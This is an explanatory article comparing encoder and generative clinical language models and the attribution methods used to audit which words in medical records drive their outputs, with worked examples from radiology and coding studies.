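# What encoder-based and generative clinical models attend to, and what expert case review can show about their reliability

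## Encoder-based and generative models that read clinical text

Hospitals keep a large part of the medical record as free text, such as radiology reports and discharge summaries. Much of the software that processes this text now runs on language models, which are neural networks that learn patterns of language from very large collections of text. Two kinds are common. An encoder-based model, such as ClinicalBERT, takes in a whole passage and outputs scores, such as the probability that a report contains an error. A generative model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama, writes its answer in words. Auditors want to know which words in the record a model relied on and whether a clinician would accept them as evidence. How they can check this depends on how the model processes text and what it outputs.

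Software that checks X-ray reports for wrong-side errors has to connect each finding with its heading and with the doctor's order. Suppose a doctor orders X-rays of the chest and left shoulder, and the radiologist covers both in one report. If "right clavicle fracture" appears under the left shoulder heading, it must be a mistake, because an image of the left shoulder cannot show the right clavicle. The same words would be fine under the chest heading, because a chest X-ray includes both clavicles. Searching for the word "right" therefore isn't enough to identify the error.

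Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) gave this task to both kinds of model in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*. ClinicalBERT received the report paired with the order, which the researchers had reduced to body parts ("chest" instead of a particular view of the chest). It returned a probability that the two texts contradict each other. GPT-4o received the report and the order in a longer prompt that told it to act as a radiologist, explained the hospital's abbreviations and gave four worked examples with a radiologist's reasoning. It returned step-by-step reasoning and a verdict. An auditor therefore has to work out what produced ClinicalBERT's probability, but can read GPT-4o's reasoning, although that reasoning may not match how the model reached its verdict.

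### Tokens and self-attention

For both models, a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. BERT, the Google encoder that ClinicalBERT is based on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). A common word is usually one token, but a rare drug name may be split into four or five, and anyone who later wants to highlight the name has to recombine them.

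Both kinds of model are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's vector in the light of other tokens. The step that does this is self-attention. For each token the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on, which gives one compatibility score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

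$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by the square root of d_k prevents vectors with many entries from producing scores so large that they slow training.

If a layer gives high weights to "right" and "clavicle" when it updates the vector for "fracture" in the shoulder report, the new vector carries information about the side and the bone. Attention maps show these weights as colours. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, and the smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A single report therefore produces 144 sets of attention weights, and anyone who draws one map has picked one set or averaged over several.

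### Reading both ways, writing one way

In an encoder, each token can draw on all the others, both earlier and later. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT for this by selecting 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. In a decoder, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a mask that sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. A decoder is trained to predict the next token, and without the mask it could copy that token instead of learning to predict it. The names come from the original translation system, in which an encoder took in the source sentence and a decoder wrote the translation.

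Developers get a label from an encoder by adding a classification head, a small layer that converts vectors into scores, often with a single matrix multiplication. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every input, and the head uses only that token's final vector, C. If W is the head's weight matrix, the label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ). To mark spans, the head instead uses each token's final vector to score that token, for example as inside or outside a finding. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task.

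A decoder scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each token of the answer depends on the instructions, the patient's note and whatever the model has already written. This complicates an audit. An encoder label is a single output, so an auditor can ask which input words raised its score, whereas a hundred-token answer is a hundred outputs, and the later ones may depend more on the model's own earlier sentences than on the record.

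A decoder can use the whole note when it generates output, because the note comes before the first output token. Within the note, however, the mask prevents each token's vector from drawing on later tokens, so the vector for a word in line two contains nothing from line four.

It is hard to tell from ordinary comparisons how much this matters, because decoders are usually far larger and trained on different data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same data with the same recipe. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters (adjustable weights) beat a decoder with 1 billion, even though the decoder had received additional training on the hidden-word task. The decoders remained better at generative tasks. *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders* (2026) also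 found an advantage for reading in both directions. It assigns diagnosis codes with diffusion language models, which read both ways because they learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text. At 4 billion parameters, the two-way model found 2.68 percentage points more of the correct codes than a matched one-way model, and it was 12.24 points more accurate on Greek cardiology texts. Diffusion models can also generate text, so they fit neither of the two usual families.

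### Architecture and form of output

People who describe models as "encoder-based" or "generative" tend to merge two separate choices, the architecture (encoder or decoder) and the form of the output. The output may be a label, an extractive answer made of spans copied from the input, or free text in the model's own words.

Encoders usually output labels or spans, while decoders usually write free text. *RadCLARE*, which detects errors in radiology reports, builds on BERT and is an example of the first pairing. GPT-4o writing out its reasoning about a shoulder X-ray is an example of the second. Encoders can also help generate text when developers attach a decoder to them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes these encoder-decoder models, in which the encoder reads the input in both directions and the decoder uses the encoder's vectors through an additional step called cross-attention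 as it writes. A decoder can also take a classification head, just as BERT does.

| | Label or copied span | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder** | *RadCLARE* detects an error in a radiology report | An encoder reads the findings of a scan, and an attached decoder writes the summary |
| **Decoder** | A decoder with a classification head marks the findings in a case report | GPT-4o explains in sentences why a report names the wrong side |

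In *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) changed one of the two choices and kept the other fixed. The task was to mark the phrases in Japanese case reports that matter for a diagnosis. Many of these phrases are long. For example, a whole statement that an antibody level was elevated at a certain value counts as one concept. The reports came from a database of about 20,000, each about 600 characters long. Physicians had already chosen the important concepts for each case, and six nurses marked the matching passages, with two nurses per report.

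The comparison had 17 entries. Five were encoders with a classification head that labelled each token as part of a concept or not. The other twelve were six decoders, each tested in two setups. In one, the decoder had the same sort of head as the encoders. In the other, it was instruction-tuned and given an instruction to copy out a sentence with markers around the concepts. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the marked text that was right) and recall (the share of the right text that the model marked). The best entry of each type scored as follows.

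| Set-up | Best model | Parameters | Tuning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, labels tokens | JMedDeBERTa(s) | 125 million | Full fine-tuning | 0.749 | 0.768 | 0.758 |
| Decoder, labels tokens | Swallow-70B | 70 billion | LoRA | 0.734 | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Decoder, writes marked text | Swallow-70B | 70 billion | LoRA | 0.751 | 0.680 | 0.713 |

Even the weakest encoder, at 0.748, scored higher than the best decoder, Swallow-70B, which has 560 times as many parameters as the best encoder. The comparison within the decoders is more informative here because the architecture stays constant and only the form of the output changes. Swallow-70B scored 0.026 lower when generating text than when labelling it, a larger difference than the 0.019 between it and the best encoder on the labelling task. The smallest decoder, GPT-NeoX-3.6B, dropped from 0.725 to 0.621. Swallow-70B's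 drop came entirely from lower recall. It missed more concepts when generating, but the ones it marked were correct slightly more often.

The gap between encoders and decoders is harder to interpret. Tsukiji and colleagues fully fine-tuned the encoders, updating all their weights. They lacked the computing power to do this for the decoders, so they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They also left the decoders' one-way mask in place. In one of their example sentences, a glucagon test comes first and the reduced insulin response it revealed comes at the end, so a decoder has to label the opening words without access to the finding. Other researchers have improved decoders at such labelling by removing part of the mask. The models that wrote out their answers were tested with only one prompt and one rather fussy answer format,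 and all the decoders were from around the Llama 2 generation. The reference labels also have flaws, and 8 of the 200 test cases checked needed a correction. The 0.019 gap is therefore not a clean measurement of what architecture contributes, though these problems do not undermine the main point about output form.

After Tsukiji and colleagues removed the markers, the generated sentences matched the originals exactly in 98.4% of cases, and the remaining differences were mostly small. A generative model instructed to copy text will usually do so, but auditors need someone to check that it did. A token-labelling model doesn't need this check because it can only label positions in the text, so its spans always appear there.

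### Words the model never received

Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can take in at once. For BERT and many of its clinical descendants the limit is 512, and Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) note in *BioClinical ModernBERT* that clinical documents often exceed it. Software commonly cuts off the excess text. In *CliniBench*, a comparison of both kinds of model at predicting diagnoses, Grundmann, Frick and colleagues (2025) gave their standard encoders the first 512 tokens of each admission note. The notes average between 625 and 688 tokens, depending on the part of the dataset, so a note of average length lost roughly its last fifth or quarter. The classifiers in *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success*, however, kept the last 512 tokens, because the later parts of those notes had looked more useful.

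An encoder with a 512-token window cannot use a word at position 600. A clinician reviewing the full chart can easily forget this limit. If the decisive sentence is past the cutoff and the model still got the case right, it must have done so without that sentence. Auditors therefore need the truncated text that the model received.

Longer input windows and chunking are two ways around the limit. BioClinical ModernBERT, an encoder from Sounack and colleagues, accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for most single notes. *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records* splits long sets of notes into chunks and combines the results, but the model cannot directly relate words in separate chunks. Current generative models have much longer windows, though the instructions and any worked examples take up part of the space.

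Words can also be lost when no text is cut. In the Japanese study, when a model labelled tokens, a character missing from its vocabulary became a generic "unknown" token, which marks the character's position but does not identify it. One of the affected characters is part of the word for roundworm.

### Shortcuts

Even when a model gives the right answer, it matters which words produced it, because some words predict the answer only in the available data. These words are shortcuts, or cues that correlate with the correct label without being valid evidence for it.

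A model trained on notes from more than one hospital can learn to recognise where a note came from and use that to predict the label, which *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls confounding by provenance. Suppose 60% of the notes from one hospital carry a certain diagnosis, against 10% from another. A phrase used only at the first hospital then predicts the diagnosis fairly well, even if it is just a line from a form. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) points to templates and automatically inserted data as sources of associations that break down at other institutions. At a third hospital with a different form, the model loses any accuracy that depended on the first hospital's wording.

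In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that did well on new X-rays from their own data source lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. A recent study of clinical text found a much smaller drop. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* describes a generative model tuned on notes from a sleep centre in Bern. Its F1, averaged over conditions, was 0.92 on Bern notes and 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database. Doctors in Bern often list a stroke patient's risk factors together in one section, and the model may have come to depend on that habit. The drop may also have occurred simply because the model was given unfamiliar kinds of notes, and the F1 scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

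Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested whether mentions of alcohol lead a model to wrongly report drug use. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, without giving it examples, whether patients' social histories documented current or past drug use. Among notes that documented none, the model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of those that recorded drinking and 29% of those that did not. When the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol from the first group, the error rate fell to 55%. The mentions therefore account for about 11 of the 37 percentage points between the groups, and the rest must come from something else in those patients' notes or from how the model treats them.

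If a model infers drug use from drinking, it will be right about a patient who does both, and the case will count towards its accuracy like any other correct answer. In a clinic where many patients drink but few use drugs, the same inference would put false and stigmatising entries into many records.

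## How to measure which words a model uses

Sakib and colleagues measured how much mentions of alcohol contributed to Llama's wrong answers by deleting those mentions and running the model again. Deletion is one of five common measures, along with attention weights, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME. All five give each input token an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributed to an output, but they define contribution differently and can rank the same words in different orders. Most also assume a single output, which suits a classifier better than a model that writes sentences.

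### Attention weights

Attention weights require the least extra computation of any measure because the model already computes them. They are the softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) part of the self-attention formula. The auditor starts from the token whose final vector produces the output. In a BERT classifier this is the special classification token, and in a decoder it is the last token before the one the model writes next. The auditor reads that token's weights, usually averages them over the heads in a layer, then picks one layer or averages across layers.

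In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020) trained a model to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They displayed the attention weights from one head for a sentence about acute and chronic heart failure. "Acute" and "chronic" had high weights whichever token supplied the query, and they took this as a sign that the words predict readmission. However, the model's other 143 heads may show different patterns. The weights also don't show what the predicted risk would have been without the word "chronic".

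A high attention weight can contribute little to a layer's output, because the layer multiplies each weight by a value vector that may be close to zero. After the first layer, each position also holds information from other positions, so a high weight on "failure" in layer 10 may reflect information from "chronic" that was added in layer 3. Researchers still dispute whether attention explains a model's output.

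Some designs make attention weights useless for measuring which words a model uses. *EHR2Path* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) presents a generative model that predicts the next hour of a hospital patient's record. The model compresses the patient's long history into a few summary tokens, and a mask stops the output from attending to the history directly. The output's attention weights on the words in that history are therefore always zero, even if one of those words decided the prediction.

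Attention can still help to find supporting text. *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Sethi, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used it to link generated answers to patients' questions with evidence in their clinical notes. The best system combined attention with clustering and was substantially more factual than prompting alone. This is useful for writing answers, but it does not show that the linked sentences caused the model to give those answers.

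### Relative attention per token

A long section of a record collects more attention than a short one simply because it has more tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, corrected for this with relative attention per token, which divides a section's average attention per token by the average over the whole input. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, applied it to models that diagnose complex cases from text and images. For section S in layer l, the formula is

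$$\text{RAPT}_S^{(l)}=\left(\sum_{i\in S}a_i^{(l)}\right)\times\frac{N}{N_S}$$

where a is the attention vector averaged over all heads, N is the number of tokens in the input and N_S is the number in the section. Because the weights add up to one, the input average is 1/N, the same as if the layer had spread its attention uniformly.

Suppose an input has 1,000 tokens, and a medication list of 200 tokens receives 2% of a layer's attention. The list's score is 0.02 × 1,000 / 200 = 0.1, which means its tokens receive, on average, 10% of the attention they would get if attention were spread evenly. Because this score is an average, it could be low even if one important drug in the list receives much more attention. If the whole 2% fell on one token, that token would score 20.

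Chen and colleagues found that Lingshu, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, gave far more attention per token to text than to images. When they replaced the history and examination findings with random tokens of the same length, the gap narrowed and accuracy at choosing the final diagnosis rose from 36.93% to 41.71%. Removing the text raised accuracy to 43.97%. The original text seems to have distracted the model, but the experiment changed the input as well as the attention, so it cannot show that the shift in attention caused the gain. Liu and colleagues found that deeper layers often concentrated on the right part of an image even when the model's answer was wrong, so high attention to the relevant evidence does not guarantee a correct answer.

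### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when the input changes slightly. It can miss important words when the model is already confident. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, a report full of evidence for pneumonia may push a classifier's probability so close to 1 that small changes to any word barely change it.

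Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline input, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input. For entry i of the input x, with baseline x′ and model output F, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, x holds the vectors of the input tokens, and a common baseline, x′, sets them all to zero. The auditor creates a series of inputs, or steps, between the baseline and the real text, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by x − x′, entry by entry. A token's score is the sum of the results for its vector. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and they recommend checking the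 total and adding steps if necessary.

The weak point is the baseline. No real text consists of zero vectors, so the path starts from an input unlike any in the model's training. For models trained to restore hidden tokens, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the vector of the mask token, which such models have learned to treat as missing information. Ordinary decoders have no equivalent token. The mask baseline is imperfect even for BERT, because its training hid only a small share of the tokens at a time, and a fully masked note would be unlike its training inputs.

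Completeness can also fail in some newer models. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path from baseline to input, and gradients do not capture that change. Over 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual output change was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 17% with 200 steps. The token rankings were still informative, since removing tokens in ranked order beat removing them in random order for 91% of the outputs tested. Such scores should therefore be read as exact percentages only with caution, even where the ranking is useful.

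### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Here the tokens are the players. Imagine adding the tokens of a note to an empty input one by one, in a random order, and recording how much the output changes when "fever" arrives. The Shapley value of "fever" is the average of that change over all possible orders. With F as the set of all M tokens, and S as any subset without token i, the formula is

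$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They define f(S) as the model's expected output when only the tokens in S are known. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the output when all tokens are known and the expected output when none are.

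Shapley values handle repetition well. If a note contains both "fever" and "febrile", and either one is enough to raise a classifier's score from 0 to 1, each gets half the credit. Deleting either word alone would leave the score at 1, so both would get a deletion score of zero.

Integrated gradients can divide credit differently from Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, so two audits that use different methods can disagree even when neither contains an error.

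The main difficulty is the amount of computation, since six tokens have 64 subsets but 30 have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It gives the most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the tokens.

Filling in the missing tokens is another problem. A common shortcut treats them as independent of the remaining tokens, which is rarely true of language. The subsets also include fragments no clinician would write. For example, a subset of "no fracture" may contain only "fracture", which has the opposite meaning.

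### LIME

LIME replaces the model with a much simpler one that behaves similarly for texts close to the note in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any classifier, since it needs only the inputs and outputs. It randomly removes words from the note to make many variants and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the original model's output f from which words are present, by minimising

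$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here z is a variant, z′ lists which words it contains, and D is the distance between z and the original note x. Variants that keep most of the note get more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The auditor limits the number of words in the linear model, and the coefficients of those words are the attribution scores.

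Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A template phrase from one hospital could cause the same problem in clinical notes.

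For text, LIME normally records only whether a word is present, so it treats every occurrence of "right" as one feature. This is a serious limitation for the combined X-ray reports, where "right" can be an error under one heading but not another. LIME's linear model also gives each word a fixed effect, although the effect of "no" depends on what follows it. The choice of distance measure, σ and number of words can also change the result. Lundberg and Lee point out that, with LIME's usual settings, the scores may not add up to the model's output.

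### Deletion

Deletion is the simplest measure to explain to a clinician. The auditor runs the model, removes a token, reruns it and compares the probability of the original output y:

$$d_i=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive score means the token supported the output, and a negative score means the output became more likely without it. Logarithms make the scores reflect relative changes, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to words, phrases and parts of a model's internal vectors. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) divides the change by the original score and averages the result over a collection of texts. The average helps identify words that matter in general, but it can hide how much a word mattered for a particular patient.

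Auditors can also delete larger pieces of the input. For *MEDSYN*, Chen and colleagues removed one type of clinical evidence at a time, such as a CT scan, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible diagnoses shifted. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Their score measures the size of the shift but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the evidence supported the chosen diagnosis or counted against it.

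Repetition is the main weakness, as the "fever" and "febrile" example showed. One remedy, also from the 2016 erasure paper, is to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. The other difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the removed words. Closing the gap can change the sentence's meaning, and a strange replacement may change the output only because the model has never seen such text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compare methods that insert end-of-sequence tokens with one that inserts words predicted by another language model. The predicted words make the text more natural but can add new information.

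### One row of scores or a whole table

Pramanik and Bastian (2026) note in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that most attribution methods were designed for encoder-based models. Applied to a classifier, an attribution method gives each input token one score for a given label, so a 300-token note has 300 scores for "pneumonia".

A generative model has a separate set of scores for every token it writes. For a 100-token answer about the same note, the scores form a table with 100 rows and 300 columns for the note, plus columns for the instructions and the answer so far. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that displays such a table as a heatmap. The auditor has to collapse the table into one row to compare it with the classifier's single row.

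A sum has the clearest meaning, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(y_{1:T}\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and y with the subscript <t means those already written. If the auditor keeps the answer fixed, the sum of a word's deletion scores is its effect on the log-probability of the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the summed log-probability as its target and leaves out input tokens such as punctuation. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead averages scores over the output tokens. Within one answer, the mean ranks the input words as the sum does, but it keeps long answers from having larger scores merely because they are long. Taking the maximum keeps each input word's highest score for any output token. This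 can reveal a word that mattered for one crucial output token, but it can also give a high rank to a word that mattered only for a minor adjective.

In an invented example, a note consists of six tokens, "Smoker with fever cough and crackles" (crackles are sounds a doctor hears in the lungs). A classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.80, which falls to 0.50 when "crackles" is deleted. The deletion score for that word is log(0.80/0.50) = 0.47, using natural logarithms. A generative model reads the same note and writes two tokens, "bacterial pneumonia". The auditor deletes each word of the note in turn and recomputes the probability the model gives to those same two tokens.

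| Invented deletion scores | Smoker | with | fever | cough | and | crackles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: probability after deletion** | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Classifier: score for pneumonia** | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.00 | **0.47** |
| **Generative model: "bacterial"** | 0.05 | 0.00 | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| **Generative model: "pneumonia"** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | **0.70** |
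| **Mean of the two output tokens** | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | **0.55** |
| **Maximum of the two output tokens** | 0.05 | 0.00 | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

For the same answer from the generative model, taking the mean makes "crackles" the top word, as it is for the classifier. Taking the maximum makes "fever" the top word, because it strongly affected the choice of "bacterial".

The choice also changes how concentrated the scores look. "Crackles" has 51% of the classifier's total score. For the generative model, its share is 64% if the auditor uses only the row for "pneumonia", 43% with the mean, and 36% with the maximum. The mean and maximum also include the generative model's prediction of whether the pneumonia was bacterial, which the classifier did not predict. An auditor who used either one might conclude that the classifier relies more heavily on crackles, although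 the "pneumonia" row suggests that the generative model does.

### Influence through earlier output

The auditor kept "bacterial" in place while deleting "fever", so even the score in the "pneumonia" row leaves out any influence that "fever" had on "pneumonia" by first making "bacterial" more likely.

Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure how much attribution falls on a model's own earlier words in short answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. On average, 29% of the attribution went to tokens the model had already generated, 25% to the question and 10% to the system prompt, which contains general instructions. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, including the one that marks the beginning of the text. These shares come from one method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so they may be quite different for a long clinical summary.

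If a generated discharge summary contains a drug that the patient never took, an attribution map may put most of the weight on the preceding words of the summary and little on the patient's notes. The notes may still have contributed to the error by influencing those preceding words. The auditor can find out which parts of the notes affected the drug name directly by holding the earlier output fixed and scoring only the notes. When Nguyen did the equivalent for his questions, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

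Walker and Ewetz try to recover the indirect influence too. They set negative scores to zero and rescale each row of the table so that it adds up to one, then follow the influence back through earlier output. Suppose 60% of the influence on "pneumonia" comes from "bacterial", and 90% of the influence on "bacterial" comes from "fever". The indirect share of "fever" is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, to which they add its direct share. If A is a square matrix of these shares for all tokens and I is the identity matrix, the calculation for every path at once is

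$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

They tested this on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, checking whether each relevant sentence's score was within 50% of an equal share. With sentence deletion on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 42% of relevant sentences passed under their method, compared with 24% under simple summing. Their method did better in 17 of 20 comparisons across models and measures. In clinical use, however, setting negative scores to zero has the drawback of removing evidence against a diagnosis, such as a normal chest X-ray in a patient with suspected pneumonia.

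### Attention sinks

Softmax makes attention weights add up to one, even when an attention head has nothing useful to attend to. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph* (2025) explains that the first tokens are a convenient place for the spare weight because every later token can attend to them. Tokens that collect this spare weight are called attention sinks.

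In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the token that marks the beginning of the text. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there was no apostrophe, the head put its weight on the first token, whose value vector was the smallest, so it had very little effect. They argue that these attention sinks help large models by keeping the vectors of different tokens from blending together. Earlier researchers saw a similar pattern in BERT, so the problem also affects encoder-based models.

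Sinks distort relative attention per token. In the 1,000-token example, if the first token takes 80% of the attention, the other 999 have an average score of about 0.2. A medication list that scores 0.1 then receives about half as much attention per token as the rest of the text, rather than a tenth. An auditor can exclude the first token and rescale the remaining weights, but this may discard relevant information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that sinks carry information about the whole input and affect what the model writes.

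### Prompts, word pieces and closed models

A generative model usually receives more text than an encoder does, as GPT-4o did in the X-ray study by Weng and colleagues. If part of the attribution goes to the instructions, the patient's report will have a smaller share even if the model uses it well. The auditor can calculate shares within the report alone, but should also publish the prompt's share. In the X-ray study, for instance, a worked example about a right shoulder could have influenced GPT-4o's answer about a left one.

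Tokenizers also affect how words rank, because they can split a word into several tokens whose scores must be combined. Suppose one model splits a drug name into four tokens with scores of 0.1 each, and the next word is a single token with a score of 0.3. The drug ranks first if the auditor sums its token scores (0.4) but second if the auditor averages them (0.1). Summing makes sense for integrated gradients and Shapley values, because these scores are designed to be added. For deletion, removing the whole name at once is better, because removing one token leaves a fragment that may resemble another word.

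Long records complicate even a classifier's single score. Huang and colleagues split a patient's notes into n chunks and combined the predicted risks with the formula

$$P=\frac{P_{\max}+P_{\text{mean}}\,n/c}{1+n/c}$$

where P_max and P_mean are the highest and average risks, and c was set to 2. With that setting, a small change to the risk of the highest-scoring chunk moves the final prediction three times as much as the same change in any other chunk. An auditor who explains each chunk separately has to include this weighting to explain the patient's overall score.

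Closed models such as GPT-4o limit the choice of method further. Users cannot see their internal weights or gradients, which rules out attention and integrated gradients. Deletion, LIME and SHAP need only outputs, but they work best with probabilities. Some services report probabilities only for the tokens a model writes, so users cannot score a fixed answer of their own. The auditor can then ask for a one-word verdict and use its probability, or run each version of the note many times and count the answers. Counting could easily miss the effect of a single word. If a verdict appears in about half of 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and for the difference between two versions of a note it is about 7.

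### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both models should receive the same cases and the same part of each record. If the encoder's input limit cuts off the end of a note, the auditor should shorten the generative model's copy to match.

The scores also need to explain the same decision. For the X-ray task, this could be the probability that a report contains a wrong-side error, with the generative model answering only "yes" or "no". If the model has to reason first, the auditor should state whether that reasoning stays fixed when words are deleted from the report. After each deletion, the auditor should rescore the original answer, because a newly generated one may be about something else. The ranking of words can also depend on whether the explanation uses log-probabilities or logits, the raw scores before softmax. When Nguyen explained the same output tokens both ways, the correlation between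 the two rankings of prompt tokens was only 0.57, where 1 would mean identical order.

Two models can be compared directly only if the same method is used on both, with the same settings. Attention weights from one model cannot be compared directly with deletion scores from the other. Even integrated gradients measures different things if it uses a mask baseline for the encoder and a zero baseline for the decoder. When one model is closed, deletion is usually the most practical method, provided the auditor uses the same replacement text for both.

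Finally, the scores for both models should refer to the same units of text, so that differences between tokenizers do not affect how many pieces of evidence each model appears to use. Whole words are a reasonable choice for short reports. For long records, sentences or sections require less computation and are less likely to leave misleading fragments. The auditor should choose the units before looking at the scores.

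## What makes a word clinically relevant

Suppose an attribution method shows that a model relied on the word "insulin" when it gave a patient a diabetes code. Before an auditor can judge whether the model should have relied on that word, someone has to decide which words should count as evidence. A token is clinically relevant if a qualified reader, following a stated rule, accepts it as evidence for the decision at hand. The definition includes the decision because a word can be good evidence for one decision and useless for another. It includes the rule because careful readers who follow different rules will mark different words.

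Most research on what makes a word clinically relevant concerns medical coding. Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, largely for billing and statistics. Coders must be able to justify each code from the text of the record.

### Four senses of relevance

People use "relevant" in at least four senses. A word is statistically predictive if the label is more or less likely when the word is present. It is medically causal if it names a cause of the illness, such as smoking, or one of its effects on the body, such as crackles in the lungs. It is acceptable as documentation if the rules allow a reader to base the decision on it. It is available if it was already in the record when someone had to decide.

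The word "insulin" is a good predictor of diabetes, but Puts, Zegers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* that it is not suitable evidence for a diabetes code, because doctors also prescribe insulin for other conditions. The coder needs a statement of the diagnosis. The same word is acceptable evidence for ICD's separate code for long-term insulin use.

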